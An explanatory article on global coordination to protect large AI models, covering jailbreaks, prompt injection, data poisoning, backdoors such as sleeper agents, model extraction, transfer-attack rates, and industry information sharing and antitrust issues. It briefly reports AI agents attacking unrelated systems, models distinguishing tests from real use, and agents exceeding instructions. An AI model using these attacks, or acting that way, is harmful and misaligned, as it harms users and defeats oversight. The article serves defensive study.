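# Global Coordination to Protect Large AI Models from Manipulation, Misuse and Harm

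## Large models, the threats to them and the people responsible

Global coordination on AI safety is the joint effort by researchers, companies and governments in different countries to protect large AI models against attacks, harmful use and unintended failures. A large model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data that can be used for many tasks. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text and computer code. Image models produce pictures from written descriptions, and vision-language models work with both pictures and text. An agent is a program built around a large model that can take actions as well as give answers, such as opening web pages, running code or paying a bill for its user. A frontier model is a large model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

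A large model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Engineers cannot find and correct a faulty rule in the model because it contains no rules in readable form. As a result, developers have trouble specifying exactly what they want from a model and making sure that they get it, according to the policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on attacks and defences, reported that even models with extensive safety training, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, gave way to advanced attacks.

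### From data to daily use

A large model goes through data collection, training, release and use, and attackers can exploit each stage in different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM (-Agent) Full Stack Safety* covers all of these stages, on the grounds that earlier surveys mostly looked at single ones.

Developers begin by collecting text, images and code, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page can therefore try to plant material in the training data. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the collections are too large to clean.

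Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model acquires its general abilities from the collected data. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to make it useful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. People often rate sample answers at this stage, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Raters disagree and make mistakes, which makes the resulting safeguard inconsistent. To interfere with fine-tuning, an attacker needs a job at the company, a share of the rating work, or a tampered data set that the developer downloads.

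A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send inputs over the internet, or by publishing the weights. Hosting the model lets the developer filter inputs and outputs, close abusive accounts and repair the model later. Once the weights are published, anyone can run this "open-weight" model, study it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers call an attacker who can inspect the weights "white-box" and one who can only send inputs and read outputs "black-box". As a middle option, some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data without giving them the weights.

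Once people are using the model, any input could carry an attack. A chatbot's input is whatever the user types. An agent also takes in the web pages, emails and files it processes, most of which strangers wrote.

### Deliberate attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer might get a horoscope from a supermarket chatbot limited to recipes by presenting the request as a scene in a story about a cook. Ma and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial attacks in the narrow sense, in which small changes to the input merely produce a wrong answer. A few odd characters in a film review, for instance, might cause a model that sorts reviews to classify praise as a complaint. Some attackers write jailbreaks by hand. Others use an optimisation algorithm or a second language model to find them, which makes attacks easy to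 produce in bulk.

In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction inside material that the model processes for another purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines it as disguising input text as an instruction from the user or the developer. For example, a gardening website could contain a hidden line telling any AI system to end its summary with a verse about turnips, and a reader who asks for a summary would get the verse. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the text of the web page in one stream, with no dependable mark to separate them. Ye and colleagues, whose work *Safety at Scale* summarises, showed that authors could put invisible text into a scientific manuscript to push an AI reviewer towards a favourable report. According to Help Net Security, prompt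 injection succeeds about half the time when the attacker gets ten attempts, and attackers can make more than ten.

Data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the finished model behaves differently. Someone who posts the same false claim on enough hobby forums, for example, might get a model to repeat it. A backdoor makes a model do what the attacker wants when its input contains a particular trigger, and behave normally otherwise. One example in *Safety at Scale* is an image model that responds to a broad word such as "drinks" with pictures of one brand. Attackers can install a backdoor by poisoning the data, interfering with the training process, or editing the weights directly.

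Help Net Security reports that a few hundred malicious documents can be enough to create a backdoor in a model, and that defending against such an attack takes far more work than carrying it out. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which Ma and colleagues include in their survey, models with a deliberately planted backdoor kept their deceptive behaviour even after safety training. A developer who inherits a tampered model therefore cannot count on safety training to remove the backdoor.

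Attackers can also use fine-tuning to weaken a model's safeguards. *Safety at Scale* reports that Qi and colleagues undermined a language model's safety training by fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it. A company that adapts a model to its customer-service records may therefore damage the safeguards by accident.

Model extraction is the copying of a model's abilities by someone who can only use it from outside. The attacker sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This training technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when the owner of the original has not agreed. The copy may have much of the original's ability and none of its safeguards. Related attacks target the training data,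 either by getting the model to reproduce passages of it or by working out whether it included a particular person's record. Energy-latency attacks, also in the survey, use inputs that make a model do far more computation than normal, which increases the owner's bill or slows the service.

### Harm without an attack

Misuse means using a model to cause harm, whether or not the user has to bypass a safeguard. A café owner who has a chatbot write two hundred enthusiastic reviews of his own café is misusing it, though an honest customer might have written any one of them. Better resistance to jailbreaks would therefore not end misuse, because the harm often comes from what the person does with the output. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats misuse as a separate risk area and divides it into help with weapons, misinformation campaigns and deepfakes, which are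 fabricated pictures, sound or video of real people.

Other harm is unintended. An agent asked to free up space on a laptop might delete the holiday photographs, and one asked to book a restaurant table might reserve three in case one falls through. No safeguard has failed in these cases; the agent has gone beyond its instructions or interpreted them in a way the user did not foresee. Shi and colleagues put the more serious versions in a separate category, autonomous AI risks. It includes deception by the model and the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that would serve almost any final purpose. They note that their emphasis on a wide range of scenarios is consistent with the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence for governments.

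An agent may combine a language model that is open to jailbreaks with a vision model that small changes to a picture can mislead. Ma and colleagues warn that a failure in one can set off a failure in the other. If an agent wrongly empties a folder, its owner may be unable to tell whether it misread the request or acted on a hidden instruction in a file, and the two problems need different fixes.

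Shi and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns harmful outputs and harmful use, from security, which concerns hacking, data breaches and attempts to knock a system offline. The distinction is more useful for sorting papers than for defending models, because a security breach can also create a safety problem. A thief who breaks into a server and copies a model's weights can then run the model without any of the developer's filters.

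### Three roles

Shi and colleagues wrote their survey for researchers, practitioners and policymakers, and *Safety at Scale* ends by calling on the same three groups to act collectively. Each group can see and change different things.

Researchers here are people who study a model from outside the company that built it. They can test its public version, examine the internals of open-weight models, and compare products from several companies, which the companies have less reason to do. They publish the flaws they find. They usually cannot see the training data, the records of how customers use the product, or the filters around a hosted model, and they cannot fix anything that runs on someone else's servers.

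Practitioners build, deploy or secure models. A developer holds the weights and the logs, so it can retrain the model, add a filter, ban an account or withdraw the product. It sees attacks on its own systems in detail, but not attacks on a competitor's. A business that builds on another company's model sees even less. It can decide which files an agent may open and which payments it may make, but it has to wait for the developer to fix the model itself.

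Policymakers are legislators, regulators and the officials who negotiate with other states. They have the least direct knowledge of the models, and depend on what others tell them unless a law or agreement gives them access. But only they can compel a company to act, spend public money on research that no company would fund, and make commitments to foreign governments.

A university group might discover that a travel-booking agent follows hidden instructions. The model's developer can then train against the flaw, the travel agency can require a customer's approval before each payment, and a regulator can order every seller of such agents to require the same approval. Each step depends on information that somebody else had first. These roles are not tied to particular kinds of employer. Company staff also publish research, and government institutes employ people who test models.

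### Where the call for collective effort comes from

*Safety at Scale* is among the broadest technical surveys of this field, and its closing pages contain one of the plainest arguments for working together. Ma and colleagues published it in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* in September 2025. Its 48 authors work in mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Britain and the United States. Two list a company as their employer, and nearly all the others list a university. The survey is therefore an example of international cooperation, but among researchers, who already routinely worked together across borders.

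The authors reviewed 574 technical papers and cited 706 works in all. They sorted the papers by six types of model (vision models, language models, two kinds of vision-language model, diffusion models for images and video, and agents) and ten types of attack. The attacks include jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors. They also include model extraction, which copies the model, and two attacks on its training data: data extraction and membership inference, which tries to determine whether the data included a particular record. The other three types are adversarial attacks in the narrow sense, energy-latency attacks and attacks specific to agents. Misuse that breaks no safeguard is not among the ten. In closing, the authors call for protection from "adversarial manipulation, misuse, and harm", which is considerably broader than the attacks they classify.

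Ma and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the research they reviewed concerned attacks and 40 per cent defences, which they read as a serious gap. The published record probably understates the work on defence, because companies build many safeguards without writing a paper about them. A count of papers also doesn't measure how well the attacks or defences work. But the imbalance fits the nature of the task, since an attack paper needs only one method that succeeds, while a defence has to hold against methods that nobody has invented yet.

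Their list of open challenges is better evidence for the worry. Much research reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, which does not measure how much harm a successful attack would do. Fixed sets of test questions become less useful once developers and attackers have seen them, and a model can score well on an old test while remaining easy to break. There is no perfect way to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded when the model gives a free-form answer. Many defences suit only one type of model, need too much computation, require access to the weights, or cannot adapt to new attacks. The authors also think developers have paid too little attention to detection and to defences that act before an attack succeeds, such as feeding useless answers to someone trying to copy the model.

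The survey ends with "A Call for Collective Action", which recommends ways to close these gaps. Researchers should shift their effort from attack to defence, build defences that work in layers with existing ones, and release shared, open-source tools for testing models. Companies that sell access to models should offer a dedicated safety API, a separate channel through which outsiders can run attacks and dangerous scenarios without disturbing the ordinary service. The survey's discussion of testing suggests why this matters. Filters on a commercial service may stop a test input before it reaches the model, so the tester learns about the filter but little about the model.

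Ma and colleagues address their remaining requests jointly to universities, companies, governments and non-profit organisations. They want international safety alliances that share findings and coordinate evaluations, secure ways to share data across borders, joint research programmes, and international competitions on safety problems. In an earlier version of the survey, which covered 390 papers, their fifth request was for countries to harmonise their AI regulations. In the later version, they ask instead for AI agents that automatically audit models for compliance with applicable rules. Researchers could largely meet this smaller request themselves, though auditing would still require rules to check against and somebody with the power to act on the findings.

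Policymakers get the least specific instructions of the three groups. The call names no institution to run the alliances, no budget and no deadline, and it does not explain why a company would invite outsiders to attack its product or why rival governments would pool their data. It also assumes that separate efforts will fall short. Hundreds of papers on attacks show that the models are vulnerable, but that alone is not a reason to think that a rich company or a powerful state could not protect its own models.

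## Why no single company or country can solve the problem alone

A rich company can repair its own models, and a powerful state can police the companies on its territory. The argument for global coordination as well rests on four claims: attacks on one model often work on others, nobody can recall a published model, harm reaches people in other countries, and competition rewards companies that spend less on safety. Researchers have measured how often attacks on one model work on others. The other three claims depend more on reasoning, and partly on statements by people with an interest in the outcome.

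### Attacks that carry over

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that adding a string of odd characters to the end of a harmful request could make a language model comply. They called the strings universal because a single one worked with many requests. To find them, they ran an automated search on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, calculating how each change to the string affected the answer. They then tried the strings on hosted models whose weights they had never seen. The success rate was over 45 per cent on Claude-1 and GPT-4 and over 85 per cent on GPT-3.5, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

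Those models are now several generations old, but attacks still transfer. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and tested them unchanged on other companies' models. They worked 20.8 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 36.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also worked 41.2 per cent of the time on a small open-weight model from Meta and 43.9 per cent on one from Google. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the most transferable attack compared worked about 43 per cent of the time on average. These studies used different requests and targets, so their figures can't show whether transfer has become rarer since 2023. The hosted models in the *JailBound* test were also no longer at the frontier by December 2026.

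A rate of 20.8 per cent understates the risk, because an attacker can try several such jailbreaks and needs only one to work. If an attacker had ten, each with an independent 20.8 per cent chance, at least one would work about 90 per cent of the time. Real jailbreaks resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why some jailbreaks transfer from one model to another and others don't. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models, collecting ten answers to each prompt from each model. Another language model scored how much each answer helped with the harmful request. They also measured the models' similarity by checking whether pairs of models internally grouped the same harmless prompts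 together. Success on one model better predicted success on another when the two were similar, and no closely similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity is only part of the explanation.

Angell and his co-authors then trained some models to imitate others, using the original models' answers to harmless questions. After this training, jailbreaks developed on an imitator worked better on its original. An attacker might therefore build a practice copy of a hosted model by asking it ordinary questions, which a misuse filter has no reason to block. This is an extrapolation, because all the targets were open-weight models without the filters of a commercial service.

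*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a simpler explanation for why jailbreaks transfer between models: developers train their models on similar data, so the models end up with similar weaknesses. In its experiments, jailbreaks written in ordinary language and developed on Vicuna transferred better than strings of odd characters to every model except GPT-3.5.

Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, attackers can practise on another company's model, where the developer they are targeting can't see them. A rival that has found a jailbreak also probably knows something useful about that developer's product. But a company's own work still makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 let through fewer than half as many of the *JailBound* attacks as the weakest model did.

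### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the developer's filters or account bans. The trained refusals remain, but Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undermine them, and almost anyone could obtain that many. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that undermining the refusals exposes less, but a user with the missing material and enough computing power can try to train the model on it.

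The larger problem is that a developer cannot recall a model once others have its weights. Suppose a developer discovers, a month after releasing an open-weight model, that it gives dangerously good advice on breaking into power stations. The developer can offer a corrected version, but the people it is worried about will keep the old one. The developer of a hosted model has the same problem if someone steals the weights.

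A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. The considerable uncertainty about what models can do is therefore a reason to wait. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

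Each open-weight release raises the level of capability available to anyone without safeguards, and other developers' refusals prevent misuse only above that level. A government can stop its own companies from publishing a model, but it can't stop people who want to harm its citizens from downloading a foreign one. Open weights also have benefits. Angell and his co-authors needed access to the models' internals to measure similarity, and few outside researchers could do such work on hosted models.

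### Harm in other countries

An attacker, the AI model they use and their victim can be in three different countries. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. A national ban on a chatbot does not stop people abroad from using it to attack that country's hospitals.

AI systems can also harm strangers when nobody intends it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasizes what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. The incident itself doesn't establish his forecast, but it does suggest that the people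 harmed by a developer's mistake may not be its customers or live under its government.

A lot of harm is local. If a pupil uses an image model to make a fake picture of a classmate, both pupils and the school are in the same town, and the local authorities are the obvious people to deal with it, even if the model came from abroad.

### Competition

A company that delays a model for two months of extra testing bears the full cost in lost sales. Much of the benefit goes to people who never buy from it, and a rival that does not delay may take its customers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which stated that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

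Their employers addressed the same subject on 12 September. In his essay, Amodei described a commercial "race to the bottom" and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two, used for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

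*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

The company leaders' calls for a joint slowdown are reasonable evidence that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, but weak evidence about how much safety work it has prevented. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Their leaders' wish to do it together suggests that they feel the pressure they describe. But they also had something to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic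 was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower race. The calls also concern pace, and a company can slow down without spending more on safeguards.

### Total, best and weakest effort

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. The usual worry is that people will free ride, contributing too little because they can enjoy what others provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the severity of this problem depends on how individual efforts combine. The amount of the good may be the sum of everyone's efforts, the largest single effort or the smallest. AI safety includes tasks of all three kinds.

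| Safety task | Effort that decides the result | Usual way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Searching widely used models for flaws | Total | Everyone searches somewhat too little |
| Inventing a defence or a test that others can copy | Best | Everyone waits for somebody else to pay |
| Denying a dangerous ability to an attacker who can choose among models | Weakest | One careless developer undoes the others' work |

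Hirshleifer found that, compared with the ordinary case where total effort determines the result, underprovision is milder when the weakest effort does and worse when the best effort does. Under the weakest-effort rule, a member who makes an effort of 3 while everyone else makes 5 gets a result of 3, so he can't free-ride on the others. Under the best-effort rule, if somebody has already made an effort of 5, another member's 4 adds nothing, so he has no reason to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

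The optimistic weakest-effort result fits AI developers poorly because it works best when every member values the good and can afford its share. A small developer may have little money for safeguards and suffer little when a stranger abroad misuses its model. Even willing members can get stuck at a low level of effort, because nobody gains by being the only one to rise above it. An agreed minimum and technical help for whoever is furthest behind both help with this. Research on new defences instead needs a sponsor willing to pay for work that others will use for free.

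A worked example shows how much the weakest member can matter. Suppose that an attacker tries five equally capable models, whose safeguards hold against him with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. If failures are independent, the probability that all five hold is the product:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.553

Raising one of the best models' chance of holding from 0.99 to 0.999 eliminates nine-tenths of its failures, but raises the probability that all five hold to only 0.558. Raising the weakest model's chance from 0.60 to 0.90 eliminates three-quarters of its failures and raises the probability that all five hold to 0.830. A developer with the best safeguards would therefore protect everyone more by helping the developer with the weakest safeguards than by improving its own.

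If failures are perfectly correlated, any attack that beats one model also beats every model with weaker safeguards. All five models then hold exactly when the weakest does, which has a probability of 0.60. Improving the best model doesn't change this. Raising the weakest to 0.90 raises the probability that all five hold to 0.90, but raising it beyond 0.95 adds nothing more because another model is then the weakest.

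Correlated failures make it slightly more likely that all the models resist an attack, but far more likely that all of them fail. If failures were independent, one attack in 50 million would beat all five of the original models, compared with one in 100 if failures were perfectly correlated. The transfer studies suggest that failures are partly correlated.

The example assumes that a breach of any of the five models does equal damage. If the weakest model is also much less capable, an attacker who breaks it gains less, and the developers of stronger models should focus first on their own safeguards.

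### Why a rival might share, and why it might stop

Telling a competitor about a flaw takes staff time and may reveal something embarrassing. Suppose that sharing a report costs a company 2 and gives its rival a benefit of 3. Two companies decide at the same time whether to share, with these results (the company's own payoff comes first):

| | Rival shares | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Company shares** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
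| **Company holds back** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the rival shares, the company gets 3 by holding back and only 1 by sharing. If the rival holds back, the company gets 0 by doing the same and −2 by sharing. Holding back is better by 2 in either case, so in a single exchange neither company shares. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had shared.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that the companies meet again and again, and that each follows the rule "share until the other stops, then stop for good". Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. A company that keeps sharing gets 1 in every round:

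1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

A company that breaks the arrangement gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, where δ is the discount factor, which gives δ ≥ 2/3. In general, δ must be at least what a company loses by sharing divided by what its rival gains.

The discount factor also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. If a company values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's but sees only a 70 per cent chance that the exchange will survive, δ is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, just too low. If both companies know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to share in it. They then have no reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first. This is a problem for Amodei's proposal, because his main reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a company that expects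 the race to end soon has less to lose by cheating.

The threat to stop sharing works only if each company can tell when the other has stopped, and a withheld report is hard to notice. Bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, can make sharing regular and withholding easier to notice. Even then, a discount factor above 2/3 makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two companies that expect nothing from each other can go on sharing nothing, however patient they are.

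### Objections

Customers already pay for safety. A bank won't buy an agent that leaks its files, so the seller has a reason to prevent leaks even without a treaty. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that market-like forces can produce a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers.

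His evidence is his own experience of hiring, but the mechanism is plausible, and it exempts a good deal of safety work from the public-goods problem. It works for safety that buyers can recognise and that protects them. A bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack another bank, and it would struggle to judge how well the refusals worked.

If every company adopts the same filter, one trick may get past all of them. The worked example gives a sense of the stakes, and the finding that similar models share jailbreaks is evidence that the danger is real. This seems to me the best technical objection to cooperation, though it counts more against uniform defences. Companies can tell one another which attacks work and still build different protections against them. Sharing information about jailbreaks that work on several models could also help with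 defence. The work on draft models that reported the 2023 figures explores whether a small model that falls for the same jailbreaks as a larger one could be used to guard it.

**Cooperation may help a rival.** The sharing example assumed that companies don't mind each other's success. Suppose each company counts a fraction s of its rival's benefit as its own loss. When both share, each gets 3 − 2 − 3s, or 1 − 3s. Once s reaches one-third, neither company gains from mutual sharing, however patient it is.

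Rivalry between states can limit how far any one of them slows AI development. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, without falling behind. He nevertheless considered some agreements more feasible than others, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. This ranking makes sense because a ban on helping terrorists gives a rival little advantage. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue channel on AI, but analysts interviewed for the ABC News report thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon.

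**Cooperation between companies may break antitrust law.** Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting competition, whatever their motives. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as signs that the companies knew the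 legal risk.

US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance, such as Justice Department letters responding to proposed arrangements. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

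The objection is much stronger against agreements to slow down than against sharing reports of flaws such as jailbreaks, because only an agreed delay takes something away from customers. Unclear law can still discourage both, because companies may fear lawsuits.

**National action is faster.** Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A legislature can bind every company in its market without the agreement of China or the EU. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this route, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep their models safe.

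Domestic rules can be adopted faster, which is a good reason to start with them, but they don't reach every model. Suppose that the four stronger models in the worked example are domestic and the weakest is foreign. If a national law raised each domestic model's probability of holding to 0.999, the probability that all five held, assuming independent failures, would still be only 0.598. Raising the foreign model's probability alone to 0.90 would give 0.830. Reaching that model requires some arrangement with its developer or its government, but not necessarily a world authority, which would have its own difficulties.

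### Which threats the argument fits

The case for cooperation is strongest for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks or weapons. The same jailbreak can work on different models, the victims may be anywhere, and an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose. The case is also strong for agents that attack strangers' computers and for data poisoning. Many developers collect text from the same public web pages, and one of them may notice a poisoned page before the others.

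Prompt injection is a shared problem, but each developer also has its own reasons to address it. A hidden instruction on a web page can manipulate any company's agent, which makes warnings valuable, and the victim is often a paying customer whom the developer wants to protect. Developers also have a strong incentive to prevent model extraction, because the stolen copy will compete with the original, but the thief may be one of the rivals they are supposed to cooperate with.

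The argument for global coordination is weak for faults such as an AI agent deleting its owner's holiday photographs, because the developer can fix the fault itself and its customers will insist on it. An alliance of frontier developers would also do little about fake restaurant reviews, since even a modest model can write them. The website that publishes the reviews is better placed to catch them.

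This argument is weakest when applied to a government that wants to use its own models for attack. Other countries would benefit greatly from that government's restraint, but under this argument it has a reason to hold back only if it fears that others will attack it in the same way.

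## Sharing knowledge of flaws and attacks

The person who finds a flaw in a large model often can't fix it, and the company that can may not be the only one affected. A jailbreak found on one chatbot may also work on others, in which case all their developers need to hear about it, preferably before the public does. If the finder works for a developer, a private agreement may let the company warn its competitors, but an outsider first has to find someone at a company who will read the report.

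### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026, the forum's executive director listed the same six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six are American companies.

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier models. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the information falls into three categories. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A report of a threat might describe the people involved, their methods or the technical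 traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

A company that learns of a vulnerability can look for the same weakness in its own model. But much of the protection against a dangerous capability has to come from outside the AI industry. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs water pumps, the water companies need a warning at least as much as rival developers do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed that developers share such discoveries with US government agencies and other private organisations. Only members can use the Forum's channel, though Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers also have voluntary arrangements with the US government.

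The agreement is deliberately limited to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A technique for producing fake restaurant reviews would not qualify. This limit probably made the agreement easier to sign, since competitors lose little by helping each other refuse requests for help with such weapons and attacks. The Forum's staff had already practised by briefing researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. These briefings tested the contacts between companies, but not their willingness to share confidential information.

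Rivals have reasons to be careful about such exchanges. A useful report on a jailbreak may reveal how a company's filters work, and criminals could use the jailbreak if the report leaked. Regular contact between competitors' staff may also raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working on the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, covers these matters in one sentence, which says that the Forum's systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

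Companies have little official guidance on what compliance requires. The US antitrust agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, later withdrew them, and began collecting comments for a replacement in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust law and export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

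The February update reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about biology or computer security that a defender and an attacker might both ask. The update does not give the number of reports, the time taken to warn other members, or the number of flaws fixed as a result. Readers therefore cannot tell how often each member shares information or how useful it is. Even the members may struggle to notice what a rival withholds, which makes the threat to stop sharing in return less effective at sustaining the exchange.

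An independent test offers some indirect, discouraging evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four frontier models in July 2026 and found a wide gap. The safeguards on the Anthropic and OpenAI models held up, while those on the Google and SpaceXAI models did not. Google had been a party to the Forum's agreement for 16 months, yet its model's safeguards were still weaker than those of fellow members Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may have received good warnings and acted on them slowly, or it may have preferred looser filters.

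### Sharing against copycats

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. Adversarial distillation is model extraction that breaks the owner's terms of service, and it threatens the companies' revenue.

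Meserole argued for stopping the copying of AI models on safety grounds. Hackers working for a foreign state might use a copy that lacks the original's safeguards, and if the copy's makers publish its weights, anyone else could use it too. Experiments by Angell and his co-authors suggest that attackers can also practise on a copy.

But Meserole's main example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, does not fully support his argument. DeepSeek has been accused of copying American models, and attackers have used its model, but this does not show that copying gave the model the abilities they wanted. The public becomes safer when companies stop a copy that would have been more dangerous than the models already available. Companies also benefit from stopping harmless copies, because those compete with the originals, though some customers would have welcomed the competition.

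The work therefore mainly protects the firms, but it also benefits the public when a copy would have made new hacking or weapons abilities publicly available. Cooperation is also easy here because the copier competes with all three companies, so each can warn the others without giving up much of its advantage over them.

The companies were still unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another, as the International Center for Law & Economics noted in comments to regulators, drawing on the Bloomberg report. Their caution is understandable, because if three suppliers share the names of suspicious customers and all refuse to serve them, the arrangement starts to resemble a boycott, and a wrongly accused customer would have few other suppliers to choose from.

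### From outside researchers to companies

Software companies once rarely wanted to hear about security holes from strangers. After years of conflict, they and security researchers settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, and the company gets a limited time to fix it, usually a few months. The finder can privately tell other affected companies during this embargo and can publish the flaw once it ends, so that users know what to repair and the company can't hide the problem.

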